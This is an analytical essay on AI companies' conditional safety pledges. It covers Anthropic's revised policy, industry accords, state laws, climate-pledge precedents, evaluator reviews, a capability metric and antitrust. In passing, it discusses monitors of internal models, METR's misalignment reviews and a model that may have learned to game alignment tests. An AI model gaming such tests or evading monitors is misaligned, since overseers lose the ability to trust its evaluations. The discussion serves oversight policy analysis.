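The post collects several people's accounts of what Anthropic had led them to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told people more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, says the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more interested in hard regulation.

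Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes that the company's early statements presented the commitments as much more ironclad than version 3.0 does, and that this showed poor judgment. But Thomas says the aim was to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work in practice.

The old policy always allowed revisions and contained the exception for careless rivals. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could use the exception only if another developer had reached a danger threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach one first. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denies that this is a U-turn and says stopping wouldn't help anyone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

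Mowshowitz expects the episode to make cooperation harder, both among companies and between companies and governments. That would hurt reciprocal pledges in particular. A rival considering stronger safeguards in return for Anthropic's must trust Anthropic to do its part, and it has just seen Anthropic withdraw a promise because of competition. Mowshowitz doesn't think the Roadmap can replace what Anthropic gave up, because a public goal makes a company more likely to act but does little to bind it once it no longer wants to.

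Anthropic may also have lost a warning signal. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz cites, welcomes the new reports but worries that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

### A high floor that breaks or a low one that holds

Suppose a company can promise a level of care of 9 or of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. It will certainly keep the lower promise. If its rivals become careless, it will keep the higher one with probability *p*, and otherwise drop to 3. Its expected level of care under the higher promise is then

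**9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 6*p***

This is above 5 whenever *p* is more than one third, so a promise that will probably fail can still do better on average than one that is certain to hold.

The average can mislead, though, because some safeguards work only above a certain strength. If a company needs a level of 7 to stop a well-funded gang from stealing its model, the lower promise never stops the gang, so the higher one is better even if the company has only a small chance of keeping it. If a level of 4 is enough, the lower promise is better because it always works, while the higher one fails whenever the company gives in.

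A promise can also affect whether governments regulate. Suppose a legislature would have required a level of 6 but does nothing because it trusts the company's promise of 9. The promise then does better than the law would have only if *p* is above one half, and probably higher still, because the law would also have bound the company's rivals. This makes Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about hard regulation the most serious of the complaints, although nobody can show that governments would have acted.

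The record suggests that *p* is low for promises that are expensive and far off. Anthropic kept the level it had defined in detail and could afford, and withdrew the levels it had left mostly undefined. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, who could recall only one exception to the rule that companies renege on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due".

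A company that wants people to believe it should therefore probably set its floor at safeguards it already runs or can build within a year or so, and raise the floor as it improves. Such a floor may add no care when the company announces it, but it becomes useful later if rivals cut back and the company would otherwise have followed. Anthropic's remaining floor is of this kind. If Anthropic keeps it, the company can't drop its screening for weapons requests during a race, but it could still go ahead with a model that a government could steal.

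### Floors that several companies share

A firm loses less by holding back when its rivals have to hold back too, so companies should be able to accept a higher floor together than any of them would keep alone. But the shared floors in AI mostly specify what companies must publish and who must check their work, and they leave the level of care to each company.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came closest to setting a fixed floor. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them. That duty doesn't depend on what rivals do, but each company chooses its own thresholds, so a lax company could comply by setting lax ones.

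The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. At least eight missed that deadline, and the commitments include no penalty for missing it. A year after the deadline, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, even though it had signed the commitments.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, deals mostly with how companies organize oversight. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and a separate internal team that checks those controls. An outside auditor should then assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

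The accord does describe a result in one provision, under which companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. But it doesn't set a failure rate or a test, so two companies with very different controls could both say they comply.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the signatories had already adopted several of these practices and points to the Hugging Face breach as a case in which such controls failed. A floor that requires a company to have a control is therefore much weaker than one that requires the control to work.

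The accord initially had no deadlines, but the six companies accepted some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. These standards could become a real floor, but each company sets its own. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

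President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Later, in October, the government's AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that it wouldn't tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The accord may be so mild because of how the companies reached it. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg calls it a start and an accord "that the whole industry could come to". If every company has to agree, the least willing one can veto the terms. A shared floor can therefore be anchored to the least careful rival from the beginning, even if none of its duties mentions rivals.

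The companies can still raise the floor. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of later laws. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

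State laws are harder to ignore. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The state can therefore fine a company that sets itself a floor and then secretly goes below it. But the company can lower the floor openly by publishing a new framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 also requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days.

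New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have limited the danger itself, though vaguely, by prohibiting developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

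Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can find that a company has broken its own rules, but can't require it to adopt better ones.

| Shared floor | Who has to keep it | Does it fix a level of care? | What it does fix | Who checks |
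|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies that signed | No; each company sets its own risk thresholds | A published framework, and no model above the company's own thresholds | Nobody in particular |
| White House accord (2026) | Six companies that signed | No; each company writes its own minimum standards | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor the company hires, and its board |
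| SB 53, California | Developers with revenue above $500 million | No | Companies must publish and follow a framework and report incidents | The state |
| RAISE Act, New York | Developers with revenue above $500 million | No, after the amendments | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The state |
| SB 315, Illinois | Large frontier developers | No | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Outside auditors and the state |

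These laws could still make a company's own floor more reliable. A company that lowers its published standards must do so openly and give reasons, and one that doesn't follow them risks a fine. But the state can enforce only what the company wrote, so cautious lawyers may prefer to write less.

### Europe's offer of 30 percent

The European Union once combined a floor with an offer to match other countries. In March 2007 its leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever anyone else did. They offered to cut 30 percent if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

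The best chance for a deal came at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. It ended with a political accord in which countries listed their own targets. The United States offered to cut its emissions to about 17 percent below their 2005 level. European leaders didn't consider their condition met but left their own offer open.

They had never settled how to measure "comparable", and the choice of base year makes a large difference. The American target was about 4 percent below the 1990 level, compared with 20 percent for Europe. But Europe's emissions had already fallen between 1990 and 2005, so its 20 percent target was only about 14 percent below the 2005 level. Measured from 2005, the United States was offering a bigger cut than Europe's floor, but a smaller one than the roughly 25 percent implied by Europe's higher target.

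The offer soon became cheaper to carry out. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that the recession had reduced the yearly cost of the 20 percent target from €70 billion to €48 billion. It put the cost of a 30 percent cut at €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the original estimate for 20 percent. Ministers from Britain, France and Germany wanted to move to 30 percent without waiting for other countries, but Poland and others resisted, and the Union never adopted the higher target.

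In 2014 the EU's leaders agreed to cut emissions by at least 40 percent by 2030, whatever other countries did. By 2020 the emissions of the 27 remaining members were about 31 percent below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic. In 2019, before the pandemic, they were already about a quarter below. The EU therefore cut emissions well beyond its floor and roughly as much as it had offered, although nobody had accepted the offer.

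The offer may have been too small to influence anyone. A further 10 percent of the Union's 1990 emissions was about 0.56 billion tonnes a year, little more than 1 percent of the world's total. Few governments would change their energy policy for that. A safeguard at one of five frontier developers could matter much more to the other four, so an AI company might have more to bargain with.

Other countries were making conditional offers at the same time. Australia promised to cut emissions by 5 percent from its 2000 level unconditionally, and by 15 or 25 percent depending on what others did. Japan offered a cut of 25 percent from its 1990 level if all the major economies joined a fair and effective agreement. Because several countries were waiting for one another, only the unconditional parts of their offers were certain to apply, and Japan's offer had none. In 2013 Japan replaced it with a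 target that would have let emissions rise slightly above the 1990 level. The Fukushima disaster had shut down its nuclear plants by then, so an unconditional floor would also have been very hard to keep.

Many pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement also have two parts. Indonesia first promised to keep its 2030 emissions 29 percent below their projected level on its own, and up to 41 percent below with international support. Conditions like this usually concern money and technology, which makes them closer to a request for help than to a matching offer. Mexico made a more reciprocal pledge to raise its cut from 22 to 36 percent if countries reached a global agreement that included terms such as an international carbon price.

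Because countries state their unconditional and conditional climate pledges separately, outsiders can count the unconditional ones alone. In 2024 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the unconditional pledges would bring global emissions in 2030 to about 4 percent below their 2019 level, and that the conditional ones would bring them to about 10 percent below. AI companies could likewise list the safeguards they will keep whatever rivals do separately from those they would add if rivals did. Anthropic partly does this by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

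### Matching offers in the laboratory

In 2015, David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued in *Price carbon — I will if you will* that climate negotiators should ask countries for a single shared promise. In a simple game that illustrates the idea, ten players have $10 each, and a referee doubles whatever they put into a pot and divides it equally. A player gets back only 20 cents of each dollar they put in, so a selfish player gives nothing.

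Now suppose everyone must contribute the lowest amount anyone pledges. If one player has pledged less than the others and raises that pledge by a dollar, everyone pays a dollar more and gets back two. Each player therefore does best to pledge the full $10, and they all finish with $20.

This rule follows the lowest pledge, like the lowest-rival anchor, yet it raises contributions. A player who pledges little loses the others' contributions and has no customers to gain, whereas a careless AI company isn't bound by its rivals' pledges and may take their business. The rule also needs a referee with the power to collect contributions, and unless there is a floor, a single player who refuses to pledge anything reduces everyone's contribution to zero.

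Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels tested a more realistic version in 2021. Players had different costs and benefits and could stay out of the negotiations. Groups cooperated more when they negotiated one uniform commitment than when players made individual commitments, as countries do under the Paris Agreement, or negotiated more complicated deals tailored to each player. Enforcement helped most when the commitment was uniform.

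In 2018, Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler published a mechanism for offers that don't need everyone to agree. Each player says, "I will contribute if at least *k* of us do," and the mechanism collects from the players whose conditions are met.

Suppose five AI companies can each adopt a safeguard that costs the adopter $30 million. Each adoption makes all five companies safer, which is worth $10 million to each of them. A company that adopts the safeguard alone loses $20 million, but if all five adopt it, each gains $20 million.

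If each of the five companies offers to adopt the safeguard only when all five do, the least willing company decides the outcome. All five adopt it if that company agrees, and none do if it refuses. If the other four had instead offered to join when at least four did, they would go ahead and gain $10 million each, while the company that refused would gain $40 million without paying anything.

In theory, players who can keep revising their offers should settle on an efficient outcome, where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. This assumes they revise their offers in ways that help them and don't leave them open to exploitation. In Reischmann and Oechssler's experiments, people contributed more under this mechanism than when they simply chose whether to give. But the mechanism carried out every offer automatically, whereas an AI company decides for itself whether to honor its pledge,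 months or years after making it.

Public review seems a poor substitute for that certainty. In 2016, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a "pledge and review" process in which groups set targets, made individual pledges and then reviewed one another's. The process led people to set higher targets and make bigger pledges, but had little effect on what they contributed. This is a reason to doubt how much a company can achieve by publicly grading its own safety goals, although, unlike the anonymous players, a company has a reputation to protect.

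A compulsory floor may also lead people to do less voluntarily. In an experiment that James Andreoni published in 1993, players in groups of three chose how much to give to a common good, and in some groups everyone had to give at least two tokens. The drop in voluntary giving offset about 71 percent of the compulsory contribution. If careful AI companies reacted similarly to a legal minimum, the law would raise the industry's average level of care by much less than it raised the least careful company's. The law could still be worthwhile, because a dangerous model at that company could harm everyone.

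### An offer that rivals can believe

Europe's leaders wrote a condition that nobody could test and then judged it themselves, by consensus among more than two dozen governments. An AI company could easily be more precise. It could promise to keep its present safeguards whatever its rivals do, and to add continuous monitoring of its internal models within 90 days if at least three of five named rivals had it running by June 1. The rivals would know what they had to do, and the company couldn't later decide that their efforts weren't comparable.

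It would also have to name a judge in advance. The auditors that six companies are now hiring under the White House accord could serve, but each will work for the company it audits. Rivals would have more reason to believe a judge whom all the companies had accepted, and whose verdict took effect without further approval from the company making the offer. The company should also say what happens if the judge can't reach a verdict, since under Anthropic's present rules uncertainty about rivals is a reason not to act.

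Choosing how high to set the floor is harder, because a higher floor leaves the company less to offer a rival. Suppose a company offers to raise its level of care to 8 if a rival adopts a safeguard that would cost the rival $20 million, and each extra point of the company's care is worth $5 million to the rival. If the company's floor is 2, the rival gains six points, worth $30 million, and accepts. If the floor is 5, the rival gains only three points, worth $15 million, and refuses. A company could therefore defend a very low floor as a bargaining tactic.

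With a floor of 2, that tactic leaves the company at 8 if the rival accepts and at 2 if it doesn't. On average, this beats a guaranteed 5 only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to accept. Nobody accepted Europe's offer, and Karnofsky believes that some AI companies would treat a competitor's restraint as an opportunity, so 50 percent seems optimistic.

The company can avoid the gamble by raising the offer instead of lowering the floor. If it keeps the floor at 5 and offers to go to 10, the rival stands to gain five points, worth $25 million, and again has a reason to accept. The company takes on a heavier burden, but only if its rival has become more careful too.

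## How can a firm establish how careful its rivals are?

A firm that promises only to meet a fixed floor doesn't need to know how careful its rivals are. Under the other three anchors it does, and so does anyone who judges whether it has kept its promise. AI companies describe their own safeguards, outsiders check some of those descriptions, and a few organizations use the results to grade the companies.

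### What one bad report does

Harrow's five rivals rest their drivers for 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60 minutes. Suppose Harrow hears one false thing about one of them.

| What Harrow hears | Lowest rival | Median | Most careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| The firm at 20 has abolished rest | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| The firm at 45 now allows 90 minutes | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| The firm at 60 has abolished rest | 0 | 20 | 45 |

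If a firm has committed only to match its least careful rival, one false report of carelessness is enough to release it from stricter precautions. A firm committed to matching the most careful company has the opposite problem, because one inflated safety claim can add to its obligations. Neither kind of false information changes the industry median unless it moves a firm from one side of the middle to the other.

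Honest errors also distort estimates of the least and most careful rivals. Suppose five rivals all have a true care level of 6, and a firm's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 4.8 and the highest about 7.2. The median will average 6 and typically be off by about half a point. With ten rivals, the lowest and highest estimates move further from the true value, to about 4.5 and 7.5 on average, while the median becomes more accurate.

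A drafter can reduce false alarms by requiring two independent sources before treating a rival as careless. If any one source has a 10 percent chance of wrongly calling a given rival careless, a firm with five rivals that relies on one source has a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If two sources have to make the same mistake about the same rival, the chance falls to about 5 percent. This works only if the sources are independent, so two journalists who read the same leaked memo would not qualify.

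A lack of evidence about rivals has opposite effects under OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing rules. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes its safeguards, so they stay in place when the evidence is weak. Anthropic has to match its rivals only when there is strong evidence that every relevant rival is careful, so with weak evidence it has no duty to match them. Better evidence would make Anthropic's duty apply more often, but it could also give OpenAI the confirmation it needs to relax its safeguards.

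### What companies publish about themselves

Companies learn about one another mainly from public documents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to share details in private. Cotra, who works at METR, often talks to researchers at AI companies who study rivals' papers and risk reports to see how those rivals handle problems such as monitoring. The documents usually lack the detail the researchers would need to copy a rival's method.

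Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify. For example, a company can report that its model scored well on an alignment test when training may only have taught the model to do well on such tests. OpenAI's account of its monitoring system, which gives a 30-minute limit for clearing a serious alert, is unusually easy to check.

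A firm can also test its rivals' released models, as any customer could. This way, it can learn a lot about whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but very little about how well the rival protects the model from theft or monitors the models it uses internally.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show how much a specialist can add. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

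For the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the August report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

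A rival that had read only the public version would therefore have overrated Anthropic's monitoring. This is one case, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a list of failures could help someone evade the monitor. But a company that chooses what to omit will probably look more careful than it is, at least on the points it writes about, while any safeguards it keeps entirely secret make it look less careful.

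Jurkovic and colleagues attribute the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was careful, either. A careless company with a weak enough model could be judged to pose the same low risk, so a pledge to match rivals' care shouldn't measure that care by their level of risk.

### Evaluators inside the company

Jurkovic and colleagues saw only a document, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it didn't ask for any redactions. Evaluators now have better terms. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six people have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto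 their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require them to redact some sensitive information.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators.

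OpenAI said it would follow Anthropic's example, and outsiders have already examined some of its safeguards. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and in October it reported that a pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A rival couldn't have learned about these from OpenAI's own description of its monitoring.

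METR's first long stay at Anthropic shows how much work this takes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Its staff spent nearly 28 person-weeks on one question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Studying five rivals in the same depth would take almost 140 person-weeks, and some of the findings would be out of date before the last study ended.

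METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Two of Anthropic's pledges about rivals apply only to highly capable models, and one way for a model to qualify is a doubling in the pace of progress. Even evaluators with months of access couldn't determine whether the pace had doubled.

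The public had even less information. Anthropic's August report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

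METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its estimate. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That is a sensible reason, but it means Anthropic is hiding the evidence specifically from its rivals, the firms a reciprocal pledge needs to convince.

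Rivals may not need all the evidence, though. If a pledge depends on whether a company monitors all its internal models, an evaluator could answer yes or no without revealing how the models work. Evidence about safeguards may also be less valuable to competitors than evidence about research speed. But rivals who see only a verdict have to trust the evaluator. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

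Gyges (2026) thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside.

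The complaint about authority matters less here than it would for a regulator, because an evaluator can inform Anthropic's rivals without having the power to stop Anthropic. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, the rivals would notice and could treat that as a bad sign. The complaint about social ties is more serious, because a rival that doubts the evaluator has an excuse not to reciprocate. A company that wants its rivals to believe a verdict could let them choose the evaluator.

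Comparing companies also requires someone to ask them all the same questions. The closest example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks and examined the risk from AI agents working inside them. A regular version of that study would be more useful for reciprocal pledges than a much deeper study of one company.

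### Grades for the whole industry

Ratings already compare more companies, though mostly from the outside. For the latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents and companies' survey answers. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The experts judged against absolute standards and decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

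| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

On these scores, a lowest-rival anchor would be 0.33, a median anchor 0.88 and a leader anchor 2.66. Adding one company, Mistral, lowered the lowest score from 0.47 to 0.33 and the median from 1.10 to 0.88. If a pledge counted only the five American companies, the median would be 2.01, more than twice the median for the full group. Even a promise to match the best company would commit a firm to only a C+ overall and a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling the most advanced AI.

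The Index measures openness as well as care. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and reviewers can't give credit for safeguards they don't know about. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework, so their low scores partly reflect a lack of disclosure. That may be the right way to grade a company, but a firm that relaxed its safeguards because a rival scored low could be responding to the rival's secrecy rather than to weak safeguards.

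Small differences between scores mean little. If one of the seven reviewers graded a company a full letter lower in every area, the company's score would fall by about 0.14, the whole gap between DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Large differences are more reliable. The study of safety frameworks also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but their scores were almost equal, at 34 and 33 percent, whereas OpenAI's Index score is 14 percent below Anthropic's.

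The grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before OpenAI described its new monitoring system and before METR's team began working inside Anthropic. In December, a pledge tied to the Index would rely on evidence at least six months old.

A rating is better suited to spotting a trend across the industry, which no single company's documents would reveal. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some cited conditions about competitors.

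### A common measure of capability

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested that companies compare themselves by a single number. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this in an essay on November 22, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on November 30 with their proposal for shared limits on AI, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

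The model reads a text piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. If it always gave the correct piece a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If it always gave the correct piece one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss:

**loss = ln(perplexity)**

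A perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69. A lower number means a better model.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

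Perplexity measures how capable a model is, not how careful its developer is. Two companies could have models with the same loss while one monitored everything its models did and the other monitored nothing. Perplexity could therefore determine when a pledge takes effect, but not how much care the pledge then requires. In OpenAI's proposal, the milestone would set the required level of care, and someone would have to define and check the milestone separately.

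A shared measure of capability would still help with some triggers. Anthropic's duty to wait while it leads depends on whether any rival will soon have a highly capable model. Regular reports of the loss of rivals' models would make that easier to judge.

But loss is an incomplete measure even of capability, because it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Anyone relying on loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI had barely advanced in that time. Companies also split text into pieces differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

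Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models. If leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

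The exchange was a small success for reciprocity. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position. On November 30 Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own, and four days later Kaplan did so, "responding in kind". Neither company had promised anything, and each could see whether the other had published. Companies could do the same with simple measures of care, such as the share of internal work they monitor or how quickly they can halt a model.

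### When comparing notes becomes an agreement

Companies could also ask each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the alignment of each other's models in a pilot exercise, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share some safety information. But American antitrust law makes companies wary of going much further.

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't stop a company from deciding alone to be more careful, or from matching what it sees rivals do. Harrow can read its rivals' published schedules and give its drivers as much rest as the most generous rival does. But if the owners of all six firms agree that nobody will drive for more than eight hours, that is an agreement among competitors that reduces deliveries.

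A published conditional pledge usually belongs with the first case, because the company writes it alone and no rival has to accept it, but the wording still matters. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which publishes newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its only competitor to collude. Its chief executive had told investors on a conference call how Valassis would end a price war if the competitor also held back. The commission didn't need to show that the competitor had agreed, and Valassis settled.

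A promise to add monitoring if rivals do is much less likely to cause antitrust trouble than a promise about prices. A promise to release models more slowly if rivals do is riskier, because customers would get less. Felstead lists output restrictions among the main antitrust concerns about cooperation on AI safety, along with price fixing, dividing markets and sharing competitively sensitive information. An agreement among laboratories to pause at a certain threshold could directly raise the concern about output.

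Good intentions may not be a sufficient defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court ruled that a private group couldn't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition was dangerous.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Courts generally require more than similar behavior by competitors to prove an agreement, and they give wide protection to companies that jointly ask the government for new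 laws. If public statements like these were enough proof, companies would have to be very careful about publishing conditional pledges.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead would consider both guidance and legislation, modeled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, the year Anthropic asked for guidance specific to AI safety.

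Without such guidance, a company can lower its legal risk by deciding on its pledge independently, publishing it, and tying it to safeguards instead of release dates or prices. It can also learn about rivals from an outside evaluator's published findings instead of private exchanges with them. Some risk would remain, because competitors can also reach an illegal agreement through an intermediary. But an evaluator who reports only whether each company has a particular safeguard gives rivals little information they could use to coordinate on anything else.
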